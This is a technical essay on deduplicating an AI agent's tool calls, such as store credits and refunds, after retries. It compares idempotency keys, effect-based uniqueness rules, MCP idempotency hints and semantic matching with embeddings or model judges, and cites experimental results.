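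| Step | First run | Second run | What the billing service does in the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Credit Ana (done) | Credit Ben | Finds the key and returns the saved success |
| 3 | Credit Ben (never sent) | Credit Ana | Sees a new key and issues a credit |

Ana ends up with $40 and Ben with nothing, while the agent has two success messages. A fingerprint would catch the mistake in step 2, because the customer number has changed. It wouldn't catch the one in step 3, because a service compares contents only when it has received the key before. In general, fingerprints can expose false merges but not false splits.

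The harness can do a stricter check itself. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging multi-agent systems, describes a replay method that returns a recorded result only if the request's position and canonical form both match the record. In the example, the harness would detect at step 2 that the request had changed and could stop before sending anything. Someone would still have to work out which steps of the two plans correspond.

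A key that names the operation is often better than one that names its position. In the example for Continuum, a workflow library for the Elixir programming language, the key for charging a card is the word "charge" followed by the order number. Any later run with that key gets the stored result. The key stays the same after a new plan or a restart under a new run ID. The shop could use the complaint number in the same way if each complaint leads to at most one credit.

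Tenzer and Smith (2024), in *What is idempotency?*, an article for Temporal, consider where such a name should come from. When a shopper double-clicks the order button, the website sends two requests. If the server gives each a random ID, the shopper gets two orders. An ID derived from the order's contents has the usual faults of a content key. Someone who loses a new pair of scissors can't order another, and adding the date to the ID fails when the two clicks fall on either side of midnight. They conclude that the key should originate as close as possible to the request itself, which here means in the browser when it creates the cart. For the shop's agent, the equivalent moment is when someone decides that the customer should have a credit.

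### When the declaration is wrong

An objection to this view is that a key is only as reliable as the caller. Li proved that resending a request until the service confirms it produces exactly one effect, but the proof assumes that the key stays the same. Trofimov and Novikov cite an experiment in which the key changed in 29 of 66 recoveries. One reply is that the harness or a workflow engine can make the keys instead of the model.

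The reverse mistake is harder to catch. If a caller reuses the first parcel's key for the second parcel, the customer loses a credit, and no fingerprint can reveal the error because the contents are identical. Still, the caller has a chance of getting this right if it tracks complaints.

A second difficulty is that when two agents receive the same task, each makes its own key and both credits go out. AWS advises an agent that delegates work to pass on its workflow's key or a value computed from it. The computed value is safer when the subtasks differ, because two different credits under one key would collide. Stripe's suggestion of deriving the key from a shopping cart's ID also lets separate programs arrive at the same key, since any program that handles the cart can compute it.

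Sharing a key doesn't always help, however. Services usually recognise keys separately for each caller because, as Stitch Fix notes, a caller can't ensure that no other caller uses the same key. For security, Jena and colleagues recommend combining the key with details specific to the client, since an attacker who guessed someone else's key might otherwise be able to read the saved response. Two agents with separate accounts at the billing service may therefore count as two callers even if they send the same key. And if the customer complained once by email and once by phone, the agents may have no common identifier from which to derive the same key.

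Expiry is a smaller problem here than with content matching, because a longer window doesn't block deliberate repeats if each new operation gets a new random key. A longer window does require more storage, and Featonby describes a risk that a future identifier collides with a much older one. Keys made from names can still block deliberate repeats. For example, if the key is a shopping cart's ID and the shop reuses the cart, a second purchase would be blocked.

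A short window is still awkward for agents, which may pause for days while they wait for a person. If a request for a credit times out on Friday and the agent resumes on Monday, a 24-hour key may no longer prevent a duplicate credit. The harness should save the time of the first attempt and, once the window has closed, search for the credit instead of resending the request. Stripe recommends storing the caller's own identifier in the record that the request creates, which makes the search much easier.

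People also disagree about what a changed request under an old key means. Suppose the agent types $200 instead of $20, gets a timeout, and sends $20 with the same key. It intends a correction, but the service can't distinguish this from a key reused by accident. Featonby thinks the safest response is to assume the customer wants a different outcome and return an error. This seems right for money. If the service treated the second request as a retry, it might return the saved response for $200. If the agent used a new key, the customer could get $220. Stripe advises sending the correction under a new key only after establishing that the original request neither succeeded nor is still running.

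None of this works if the service ignores the key. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) reports tests that deliberately caused failures in agents' tool calls. No effects were repeated when actions kept stable identities and the service honoured them, although the tests didn't separate the contributions of these two conditions. Preventing duplicates didn't tell the agent what had happened. When the researchers removed the step that consulted the service after a failure, uncertain outcomes stayed uncertain.

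For services that don't support keys, the harness can limit duplicate effects. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) describes a system that records each attempt before sending it. After a crash, the system does not resend an unresolved call until a person decides what to do. If *k* calls were under way and the person orders them all to run again, up to *k* effects may occur twice, a risk that a key honoured by the service would remove.

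### The five pairs

The next table assumes a careful caller. The harness creates one key for each intended credit or refund, saves it before sending the call, and reuses it for every attempt. The billing service computes a fingerprint from the customer and the decimal value of the amount, but not the note. Limits apply to the number of keys, and each approval covers one key.

| Pair | Keys | What takes effect | What a limit counts | Approval |
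|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identical retry | Same | Right: one credit | Right: one | Right: carries over |
| 2. Identical call for a second complaint | Different | Right: both credits | Right: two | Right, unless the manager approved such credits in general |
| 3. Reworded retry | Same | Right: one credit | Right: one | Right, unless the wording matters |
| 4. Refund after a credit | Different | Wrong: both go out | Right if it adds up the money: $40 | Right: needs a new one |
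| 5. Two $10 credits for one of $20 | Different | Right: both go out | Right if it also adds up the money | Probably wrong: asks again about an approved total |

In pair 3, the customer sees the note from whichever request ran. If the first request went through, the reworded note has no effect.

The result for Pair 5 depends on how the harness makes the keys. If it used one key for the whole $20, the service would block the second $10, just as content matching does. The harness could instead give the halves related keys, such as the approval's number followed by 1 and 2. Both credits would then go out, and the harness could match them to the same approval and add them up.

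A shared key would help less with pair 4. Stripe's API v1 would return an error if a refund carried the credit's key, because the two use different endpoints. API v2 would probably process the refund, since its keys apply only within one API. The caller would share the key only if it had already noticed that the refund repeats the credit, and it could then avoid sending the refund at all.

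## The view that actions are the same when they have the same effect

On a third view, software should compare what the actions change in the world. If a shop owes a customer $20 for a late parcel and has already credited it, any further payment for that parcel is a repeat, whichever tool sends it. Comparing the actions' contents or checking a caller's key does not stop a refund that follows the credit.

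People who complain about a duplicate usually object to its effect. A customer whose balance is right doesn't mind if the agent sent the request four times. Comparing effects also works when the caller has lost its records. A harness that lost its keys in a crash can still look up the account, and so can a second agent that never had the keys. If the only requirement is that one copy of a workload runs, it doesn't matter who started it. This answers one of Featonby's objections to checking what was running, which was that another process might have started the workload.

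### Defining the same effect

An action's effect depends on the state it starts from. If *s* is the state of an account and *f*(*s*) is its state after the action, the action is idempotent when *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*) for every *s*. Setting a balance to $20 is idempotent, but adding $20 is not, because doing it twice raises the balance by $40.

*RFC 9110*, the standard for web requests, has a looser test. It counts a request as idempotent if repeating it has the same intended effect as sending it once. The intended effect is what the user asked for, so the server may still log each request or keep a history of revisions, and its replies may differ. PUT requests, which replace a resource's state with a new one, and DELETE requests are idempotent. POST requests, which hand over data for the resource to process by its own rules, are not guaranteed to be. A client that loses its connection can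 automatically resend a PUT, but it shouldn't automatically resend a POST unless it knows that this particular request is safe to repeat or can detect that the original never took effect.

Idempotence describes what happens when one action is repeated, but a harness has to compare two actions. Two calls that each add $20 have the same effect from any starting point, yet the second still adds another $20. To prevent duplicates, it is more useful to check whether the new action would change anything now that the earlier one has happened. This test doesn't give an equivalence relation, because the result can depend on the order of the actions. After "make sure the customer has at least $50 in credit", the request "make sure the customer has at least $20" changes nothing, but in the opposite order the $50 request may well change something.

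### Four ways to write a credit

Programmers can often rewrite an action so that a repeat does no harm. In the table below, the customer starts with a balance of $0. The first request succeeds, but the response is lost. The cells show the final balance.

| Request | Sent again at once (should be $20) | Sent again after the customer spends $5 (should be $15) | Credit for a second parcel (should be $40) |
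|---|---|---|---|
| Add $20 | $40 | $35 | $40 |
| Set the balance to $20 | $20 | $20 | $40, if the agent reads the balance and asks for $40 |
| Set the balance to $20 if it hasn't changed since the agent read it | $20 | $15 | $40, if the agent reads the balance and asks for $40 |
| Create a $20 credit for complaint 1042 unless one exists | $20 | $15 | $40, under complaint 1043 |

Setting a value instead of adding to it prevents the immediate duplicate, but a late retry gives the customer back the $5 they have spent. This happens even though the action is idempotent, because the customer spent the money between the two attempts. Engmark warns in *Faux idempotence* that trying to do X twice almost always turns into X, Y, X, where Y is out of the programmer's control. Featonby's example of the terminated server has the same pattern. A program that checked only whether the server was running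 would start a new one after the customer had deliberately shut it down.

The third row is a *conditional write*. The request includes a test, and the server makes the change only if the test passes. HTTP offers tests based on a version label or the date of the last change. They exist mainly to prevent "lost updates", in which one client overwrites another's change without having seen it.

A conditional write stops a blind resend, but an agent can accidentally bypass it. Suppose the agent reads the rejection, looks up the balance and finds $20. If it assumes the $20 was there before and asks to set the balance to $40, the test passes because the balance hasn't changed since the agent looked it up, and the customer gets a duplicate credit.

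*RFC 9110* also lets a server report success when a test fails but the requested change appears to be in place already. The response to the client's first request may have been lost, or another client may have made an equivalent change. Only the effect counts under this rule, and the standard warns that this is risky when several clients send very similar requests without cooperating. For example, two support agents could each read a balance of $0 and try to set it to $20, for different parcels. The first succeeds. The second fails its test, but the server reports success because the balance is already $20. The customer then has $20 instead of $40.

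### Rules on a business identifier

The fourth row avoids these errors because it describes the credit more fully. A *business identifier* is a number the business already uses for something real, such as an order, a parcel or a complaint. If the billing database allows only one credit per complaint number, it will reject a second one. The database checks this rule and adds the credit in one step, so two agents that submit credits for the same complaint at the same time can't both succeed.

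This separates the first two pairs of actions. The retry after a timeout is for complaint 1042, which already has its credit, while the credit for the second parcel is for complaint 1043, which doesn't. The argument that no comparison can distinguish two identical calls still holds, but the shop has changed the tool so that these calls are no longer identical.

For this to work, each complaint needs a number before the agent issues any credit. If the agent opens the complaint as part of the same job and the job restarts, it may open two complaints about one parcel and pay both. A parcel number would be safer, because it exists before anyone complains. The credit also has to keep the complaint number permanently, and "one credit per complaint" has to be the shop's real policy. If a manager later tries to add $10 to an earlier credit as an apology, the database will reject it.

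The complaint number resembles an idempotency key that names the operation, but it belongs to the credit and not just to the request. The rule will still catch a retry three months later, whereas a key may expire after a day. The rule also applies to programs that send no key.

A uniqueness rule on credits alone would block the second of two $10 credits and let the refund through. To handle both cases, the shop can record how much it owes for each complaint and keep credits and refunds in one table. Before making a payment, the service checks that the total for that complaint would stay within the amount owed. If the shop owes $20, the service allows two $10 credits but blocks a refund after a $20 credit.

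This rule can work even if the agent mixes up its calls. If the agent sends the first $10 twice, the duplicate takes the place of the second half. The service then rejects the real second half, and the customer still ends up with $20. But the service has to check the total and make the payment in one step. Otherwise, two agents could both see a total of $0 and both pay.

### Deciding which effects count

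A repeated request always changes something, because it uses processing time and memory and usually leaves a line in a log. Someone has to decide which changes matter before calling the request harmless.

*RFC 9110* leaves out log entries when comparing effects, which is sensible for a shop's accounts. But as Pat Helland points out in *Side Effects, Front and Center!*, one system's side effect may be another system's main business. Prerit Munjal, in slides for a conference of tool developers, includes emails, audit records and usage meters among the things that a repeat must leave unchanged. If a retry added a second audit record, an auditor who estimates the number of credits from those records would count two. If the billing company charges the shop for each request on the meter, the retry would also cost the shop money.

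An operation's name doesn't show whether repeating it is safe. Shopify's *Idempotent requests* explains that requests to update or delete something are generally idempotent and need no key. But some of them, such as the one that sets the items in a stock transfer, may have side effects that aren't idempotent, so Shopify requires a key for those. A developer who looked only at the list of items would wrongly conclude that a repeat was safe.

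Content matching has the same difficulty, because someone must choose which arguments to compare. The effect view requires choosing which results matter instead, which is probably easier for a manager. A manager may have no opinion about which fields of a call matter, but will know whether it matters that the customer received two emails.

### Effects that are not states

The shop can write a credit as a state, such as "complaint 1042 has $20". An email is harder to write this way because sending it is an event. After sending the message, the shop can't set the customer's inbox to "contains one apology".

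The shop can record "apology sent for complaint 1042" and check the record before sending. But the record and the email are in different systems, so the program can't save one and send the other in a single all-or-nothing step, as a service can when it saves a key and creates a new server. If the program crashes between the two steps, the customer gets no email if the record was saved first, or two if the email was sent first. A mail provider that accepts idempotency keys would solve this problem for the shop, but the provider would then have a similar problem with the customer's mail server.

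The engineer Marc Brooker (2014) wrote that he knew of no nice solution for all side effects and suspected that none exists. He recommended idempotence as the simplest approach that works well in practice. For emails, the shop has to choose between the risk of sending a message twice and the risk of not sending it at all. A duplicate apology is mildly embarrassing, so the shop might send first and record afterward. For a message that tells a supplier to ship goods, it might record first and then send.

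### The idempotent hint in MCP

To use any of this, a harness needs information about which tools are safe to repeat. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. A program that offers tools through MCP, called a server, can attach a label named "idempotentHint" to each tool. According to the MCP schema, a value of "true" means that further calls with the same arguments have no additional effect on the tool's environment. The default is "false". A post about these labels by the Model Context Protocol project (2026) gives the example that a client can safely retry after a failure if the hint is true.

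The definition covers only calls with the same arguments, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a retry with a reworded note. It also doesn't show whether the tool can carry out a deliberate repeat. A credit tool that ignored every repeat of an identical call would meet the definition, but it would not issue the credit for the second parcel. If the complaint number is a required argument, the tool can meet the definition and still issue both credits.

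A single label also has to cover everything the tool does. A tool for updating support tickets might close a ticket, which is safe to repeat, or add a comment, which isn't. The group that works on these labels for the Model Context Protocol lists it as an open question whether a tool's label should be able to change from one call to the next.

The label is a hint because nothing guarantees that it is accurate. According to the schema, hints might not describe a tool faithfully, and clients should never base decisions on hints from servers they don't trust. A label could be deliberately false, or the server's developer could have overlooked an effect, as with the stock transfer. Many servers also leave the labels out. The project's post distinguishes hints from contracts. If a label is useful only when it is true, the software that runs or authorises the call should provide the guarantee.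 By that standard, a client needs more than a hint before it automatically repeats a payment, since a false hint would lead to a second charge.

The current version of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, seems to leave the hint unchanged, since the project's list of changes, *Key Changes* (2026), doesn't mention it. Two other changes make it more important for tools to handle repeats well. A client can no longer resume a response that breaks off partway, and has to send the request again with a new ID. And when a tool needs confirmation from the user, the client now sends the original call again with the answer attached, according to the project's release announcement (2026). A badly written tool that issued the credit before asking for confirmation could issue it twice.

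MCP has no standard field for an idempotency key either. In March 2026, a developer with the username MarlzRana proposed adding one to the protocol's Python library. A maintainer closed the proposal because the library can't add fields that the specification lacks, and said the project had left keys to a future proposal. The July list of changes doesn't include one. A tool that needs a key or a complaint number therefore has to take it as an ordinary argument, which the model fills in unless the harness does. In its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the US National Security Agency warned that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency and that developers may implement it badly or overlook it.

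### Checking the result before retrying

When a tool isn't safe to repeat, the harness can check whether the effect is already there. Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper that does this with a verifier for each tool, a read-only check that returns "true", "false" or "unknown". After an unclear response, the wrapper waits and runs the verifier. If the result is "true", the wrapper reports success. If it is "false", the wrapper sends the call again with the same idempotency key. If it is "unknown", the wrapper doesn't resend the call but checks again later if it has attempts left.

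The verifier has a third answer because a service may not show a change immediately. A verifier limited to "true" and "false" would have to return one of them without enough evidence, and a wrong "false" leads to a duplicate. The verifier also has to check the whole result. For an invoice, it checks that the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount, since a request that failed partway can leave an incomplete row.

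The researchers tested the wrapper in a simulator with Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulator introduced timeouts, delayed updates, partial writes and conflicts at three levels. At the highest level, the probability was 35 per cent for a timeout and 25 per cent for a delayed update. They compared the wrapper with an agent instructed to retry directly, without checking and without keys. Each of the twelve combinations of task, level and agent ran 25 times, for 300 runs in total.

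| Task | Faults | Runs with duplicates, direct retry | Runs with duplicates, wrapper | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 0.050 |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 0.062 |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 0.004 |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 0.016 |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

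The *p* column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the wrapper had no effect. Mansoor and colleagues write at one point that the reduction is significant in every setting, but two of the six results narrowly miss the usual 5 per cent threshold (the first is 0.0502 before rounding). But all six results show fewer duplicates, so the wrapper very likely did reduce them in this simulator. The effect on completed tasks was less consistent. The only statistically significant change was in the customer-activation task with many faults, where success rose from 64 to 100 per cent.

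The comparison makes the wrapper look somewhat better than it should, because the other agent had instructions to do the unsafe thing. It also doesn't separate the effect of the check from that of the keys. In a separate test on the customer task, direct retries led to duplicates in about 42 per cent of runs, the full wrapper in about 28 per cent, and a version that checked but never retried in about 20 per cent. The version without retries also completed slightly more tasks than the full wrapper, 80 per cent against 72. Checking seems to account for most of the benefit, and retrying after the check may not have helped.

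The wrapper still left duplicates in up to a fifth of the main runs. A verifier that reads outdated information can return "false" even though the action succeeded, and no check can rule out a late commit, which takes effect afterward. Mansoor and colleagues wrote the verifiers by hand for just two tasks, and real services may fail in ways the simulator didn't include.

Whether a run counts as successful can depend on which effects are checked. When there were many faults, the wrapped agent succeeded at every customer task, but a fifth of those runs contained a duplicate effect. The success condition given for this task covers the customer's status and activation time but not the number of welcome messages, so an agent could meet it and still send two.

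A verifier for the shop's credits would need similar care. Suppose it checks whether the customer has a $20 credit, and the request for the second parcel fails before it runs. The verifier finds the credit for the first parcel and returns "true", so the agent reports success and the customer never gets the second $20. Checking for a credit for complaint 1043 instead would give the right answer.

### Different histories with the same result

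An end state doesn't show how it came about. A customer with a $20 credit may have received it once, in two halves, or as a $40 credit from which the shop later took back $20. The balance is the same in all three cases, but the history can matter to the customer. One example is the refunded double charge that Li still counts as a duplicate, which matters more if it overdrew the customer's account.

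Limits raise the same problem. If an agent issued and cancelled the same credit fifty times, the balance would end up unchanged. The agent would not exceed a limit on money in the account, though a limit on the number of credits should have stopped it long before the fiftieth. The service therefore has to record every change as well as the current total. It can then compare actions by the changes they made, but it also has to decide which changes belong together, using the complaint number that links them.

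### The five pairs

The table applies if credits and refunds share one record, every payment carries a complaint number, and the shop has recorded that it owes $20 for each complaint. The service checks the total and pays in one step. Limits apply to the amount and number of payments made, and an approval covers a result, such as "$20 for complaint 1042".

| Pair | Does the second action still change anything? | What takes effect | What a limit counts | Approval |
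|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identical retry | No, if the first one worked | Right: one credit | Right: one | Right: carries over |
| 2. Identical call for a second complaint | Yes, under the new complaint number | Right: both credits | Right: two | Right, unless the manager approved such credits in general |
| 3. Reworded retry | No, if the first one worked | Right: one credit | Right: one | Right, unless the wording matters |
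| 4. Refund after a credit | No, the amount owed is already paid | Right: the credit alone | Right: $20 | Wrong: also covers a refund |
| 5. Two $10 credits for one of $20 | Yes, until the total reaches $20 | Right: both go out | Right: $20 in money, two in number | Right, if the manager cared about the total |

This is the best result so far, but it depends heavily on the shop's complaint numbers. Without them, the service would have a record only of the $20 the customer received, and it would get pair 2 wrong, as a content key does. Many tools that agents use have no such numbers, because nobody numbers the reasons for sending an email or editing a file.

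In pair 4, the service stops the refund because it treats a credit and a refund as the same effect, $20 in compensation. As with content keys, the shop needs a narrower description for approvals than for preventing duplicates. If the customer asks for cash, cancelling the credit brings the total for the complaint back to zero, so the service will allow the refund once the manager approves it.

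## The view that actions are the same when they mean the same thing

A fourth view is that software should ignore wording and treat two actions as the same if they mean the same thing. A model that tries an action again often words it differently. *CausalPlan* (2025), a study of agents that work together, gives the example of a model that wrote one cooking step as "put_onion_in_pot()", as the same text followed by a full stop, and as "put_onion_In_Pot". A canonical form removes differences like these, but a rule that recognises two apologies as the same apology is much harder to write.

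The best argument for this view is the reworded retry in pair 3. The other methods catch it only if the tool has its own rules, the caller kept its key, or the service stores complaint numbers. A tool that sends email may have no place for a key or a complaint number, and a content key can't leave out the email's text, because the text is most of the action. A test of meaning needs nothing from the caller or the service, and it could work on a tool that has no rules of its own.

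Agents also often reword their requests. In *Cortex*, Ruan, Bi and colleagues (2025) studied a *semantic cache*, which reuses an earlier answer when a new request resembles an old one. On one set of search questions, their cache answered more than 85 per cent of the agent's tool calls, while a cache that required identical text answered fewer than 20 per cent. They built the test from clusters of similar questions, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use.

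### Lists of accepted values

The most predictable way to ignore differences in wording is to list the wordings that count as equal. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* grades models' tool calls in roughly this way. Its checker turns each call into a syntax tree, an outline of the call's structure without the spacing and punctuation. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) reports that the function's name and the types of its parameters must match, and lists must be in the same order. If a task needs several calls, all of them must be right. According to *ChatGLM* (2024), the leaderboard compares the call with the function's documentation and a set of possible answers.

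For the $20 credit, the set might contain one customer number, the amounts 20, "20" and "20.00", and any note. The retry in pair 3 would then match. The checker always gives the same verdict on the same call, and *Notation Matters* (2026) points out that it avoids the cost and variance of a model judge.

The people who run a leaderboard can prepare the answers in advance because they also write the questions. A harness's developers can't predict what the agent will request next, but the harness could generate a list of acceptable calls when a manager approves a credit, because the approval specifies the customer and the amount. Free text remains a problem because nobody can list every acceptable apology. *PluginEval* (2026), another test of tool calls, therefore uses a language model to compare the arguments with those in a call that a person has verified.

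Lists can cover tools as well as values. *AgentLens* (2026), which compares the work of coding agents, puts three text-search programs in one group and treats any two commands from that group as equivalent if they share enough words. It gives these matches a confidence of only 0.70 to 0.85.

### Embedding similarity

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, it is

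cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |*a*| is the length of *a*. A score of 1 means that the two point in the same direction. The harness stores the embedding of every call, finds the stored call closest to the new one, and treats them as the same if the score reaches a threshold. AWS's *AGENTCOST04-BP03 Implement intelligent caching and failure handling for tool results* recommends this for tool parameters, with a weather service and a reference knowledge base as its examples.

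Real embeddings often have a thousand numbers or more. The three-number embeddings below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Request | Illustrative embedding | Similarity to the first request |
|---|---|---|
| Credit $20 to order 118 | (3, 4, 0) | 1.00 |
| Credit $20 to order 181 | (3, 4, 1) | 0.98 |
| Put twenty dollars of store credit on order 118 | (5, 3, 0) | 0.93 |

For the first two requests, the products add up to 9 + 16 + 0 = 25. The lengths are 5 and about 5.10, so the similarity is 25 / 25.5, or 0.98. A threshold of 0.95 accepts the wrong order and rejects the paraphrase. A threshold of 0.90 accepts both, and one of 0.99 rejects both. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) states the general rule that if an invalid match scores at least as high as a valid one, every threshold that admits the valid match also admits the invalid one.

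Measured scores show the same pattern. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that differ only in the words "very well". Their similarity was 0.96, but negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

Embedding models are particularly weak on numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20 per cent and 5 per cent. On average, the right answer's embedding was closer to the question's 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This tests whether embeddings capture numerical size, which doesn't matter for an order number. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) is more relevant to orders 118 and 181. It found that numbers that look alike, such as those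 that share digits, often get closer embeddings than numbers that are close in value.

### A language model as judge

The third method is to ask a language model whether two calls are equivalent. A prompt in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) gives the model the user's request, the tool's description and the two calls. The model has to consider whether the calls use the same tool, whether their values mean the same thing (as "NYC" and "New York" do), and whether the user would get the same result. It writes out its reasoning, then answers yes or no.

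*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, as a judge of 2,640 pairs of tool calls. When the tool and arguments were identical, the model called 2.3 per cent of the pairs contradictory. When the tool was the same but the arguments differed, it called 6.1 per cent of the pairs a match. The researchers checked 30 pairs by hand and agreed with the model on 29, but 30 pairs are too few to show whether the 6.1 per cent were mistakes or real paraphrases. The 2.3 per cent were clearly mistakes, and they break the rule that an equivalence relation must treat everything as the same as itself. A harness can easily prevent them by checking for identical calls before consulting the judge.

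In *CARE-PO* (2026), a model judge also agreed well with a mechanical rule for near-duplicates. The rule flags a call that uses the same tool as an earlier one if the words of their arguments overlap by at least 80 per cent and their results by at least 90 per cent. It flagged 1,307 calls, and the judge considered 96.9 per cent of them blind retries. The judge's agreement covers only flagged calls, so it doesn't show how many retries the rule missed. Because the rule needs the call's result, it can detect a wasted search afterwards but can't prevent a second payment. Word overlap also has the same weakness as embeddings. Two requests that share 23 words and differ only in the order number have an overlap of 23/25, or 92 per cent.

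A judge takes time, which matters a great deal for a cache. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) therefore runs the judge outside the path of the live request, so the verdict affects only later requests. A harness can't do the same with a payment, because it needs the verdict before it sends the money. But a short delay matters less for a payment, since few customers would notice if a credit took another second.

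### Error rates in semantic caches

*Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (Merchant, Bhure and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test to an agent's actions. It tests a cache built for an agent that answers questions about industrial equipment by calling tools. The cache looked for stored questions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, then required a score of at least 0.92 from a small judge model. Of 80 test questions, 48 were paraphrases of cached questions and 32 were not. The cache reported 36 matches, 9 of them wrong, and missed 21 of the 48 paraphrases.

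In one case, someone asked for the tonnage readings of Chillers 6 and 9 in the first week of December 2020. The cache returned an answer about the load on Chiller 6 in June 2020, and the judge scored the match 0.97. Real paraphrases scored between 0.5 and 0.95, so no threshold on the judge's score would have rejected this match and accepted them. The count may also make the cache look more accurate than it is, because it seems to treat any match for a paraphrase of a stored question as correct, including a match to the wrong stored question.

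Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, tested fixed cosine thresholds on 60,000 chat prompts and 150,000 search queries. The table combines their results with those for the equipment agent, including a smaller test on 50 questions. For the chat prompts and search queries, the last two columns are calculated from the published rates, and "missed" means the share of correct matches found at a threshold of 0.80 that were lost at the stricter threshold.

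| Data | Threshold | Matches that were wrong | Correct matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 equipment questions | 0.75, then judge at 0.92 | 25% | 44% |
| 50 equipment questions | 0.75, then judge at 0.92 | 33% | 33% |
| Chat prompts | 0.80 | 11% | Baseline |
| Chat prompts | 0.97 | 7% | 23% |
| Chat prompts | 0.99 | 7% | 62% |
| Search queries | 0.80 | 40% | Baseline |
| Search queries | 0.97 | 17% | 54% |
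| Search queries | 0.99 | 13% | 81% |

Raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 removed many correct matches and barely improved the accuracy of the remaining matches. Some of the apparent errors aren't real, because a human check found the benchmarks' labels unreliable at high similarity. Even so, a stricter threshold seems to reduce wrong answers mainly by reducing the total number of answers.

Xin and Abouelseoud also added a small model to check uncertain matches. On search queries, depending on the settings, 21 to 50 per cent of the matches it approved were wrong, and 33 to 74 per cent of those it rejected were right. At most settings, raising the similarity threshold would have worked better. After they trained the checker on examples from each dataset, it beat fixed thresholds at all 18 settings they tested. But on several years of customer-support messages, training made the checker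 worse because the proportion of correct matches had changed over time.

Other studies also suggest that no threshold suits every kind of request. *KGCache* (2026) used 0.90 for one set of questions and 0.95 for another. *SemReuse* (2026) tested a cache for natural-language filters over documents. A threshold of 0.8 more than halved the number of model calls but reduced precision to 0.900 and recall to 0.915, so a tenth of the returned items were wrong and 8.5 per cent of the right ones were missing. A threshold of 0.9 restored accuracy but saved little more than exact matching did.

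The judges in these caches are small. A leading model of late 2026 would probably tell Chiller 6 from Chiller 9 reliably, so better judges should prevent many of these errors. They won't help with pairs 1 and 2, because the two calls in each pair are identical and so have the same meaning.

### Setting a limit on errors

Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *vCache*, let the operator choose a maximum error rate, δ. They found that the similarity scores of right and wrong matches overlap heavily and that the best threshold varies from one stored prompt to another, so their cache learns a separate rule for each. Suppose it estimates that a stored answer is right with probability *p*. If *p* is at least 1 − δ, it reuses the answer. Otherwise it runs the model again with probability

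τ = (1 − δ − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

With δ = 1 per cent and *p* = 95 per cent, τ is 0.8, so the cache reuses the stored answer one time in five, and the chance of a wrong answer is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 per cent. Whenever it runs the model, it compares the new answer with the stored one and updates its estimate of *p*. Because it has only a few observations for each prompt, it uses a deliberately low value of *p*.

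The guarantee assumes that requests are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and that the chance of a correct match rises with similarity along an S-shaped curve. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested vCache on five query streams with three error limits each. It stayed within the limit in 14 of the 15 combinations, while fixed thresholds from 0.97 to 0.99 did so in 9 or 10. Their own system, Surplus, stayed within the limit in all 15. It shares evidence among paraphrases and tightens its rule when errors accumulate faster than the limit allows.

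This safety makes the caches miss many repeats. With a limit of 1 per cent, vCache reused answers for 3.5 per cent of the search queries and Surplus for 6.9 per cent. Xin and Abouelseoud's version of vCache reused answers for only 0.8 per cent, perhaps because it stored every request separately and so had too little evidence about each one.

The limit also applies only to disagreement with the model's own answer. *Many Steps into One* (2026) rebuilt vCache for agents and found that 62 to 92 per cent of the reused answers were wrong, because the model itself was often wrong.

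### Why a payment is different from a search

When it is unclear whether a request matches an earlier one, a semantic cache can safely run the request again. If the cache misses a repeat, the operator pays for another search, and Ruan and colleagues put the price of a Google search call at half a cent. A wrong match gives the agent an irrelevant result, which it may notice and correct.

Training can tolerate even looser matching, because a wrong match adds noise but doesn't cost customers money. *CacheRL* (2026) uses stored tool results while training a model. If it finds no exact match, it looks for a similar call, and if there isn't one, it returns any stored result from the same tool.

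The harness is meant to prevent a credit request from running twice. If it misses a match, the shop pays the customer twice, and if it wrongly matches two different credits, a customer doesn't get the $20 the shop owes. *SemanticALLI* (2026) suggests stricter thresholds when a query concerns high-stakes figures. That makes sense for a cache, where a stricter threshold only adds computing time. For payments, a stricter threshold blocks fewer legitimate credits but lets through more duplicates.

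The methods for limiting errors don't transfer to payments either. vCache limits wrong matches but not missed ones, and it learns by running requests it is unsure about. Cortex similarly adjusts its judge's threshold by resending a sample of recent queries to the live tool. A harness that did this with credits would issue real money, and the reply "credit issued" wouldn't show whether the customer was owed a second credit. Retries also tend to arrive together after an outage, so they aren't statistically independent.

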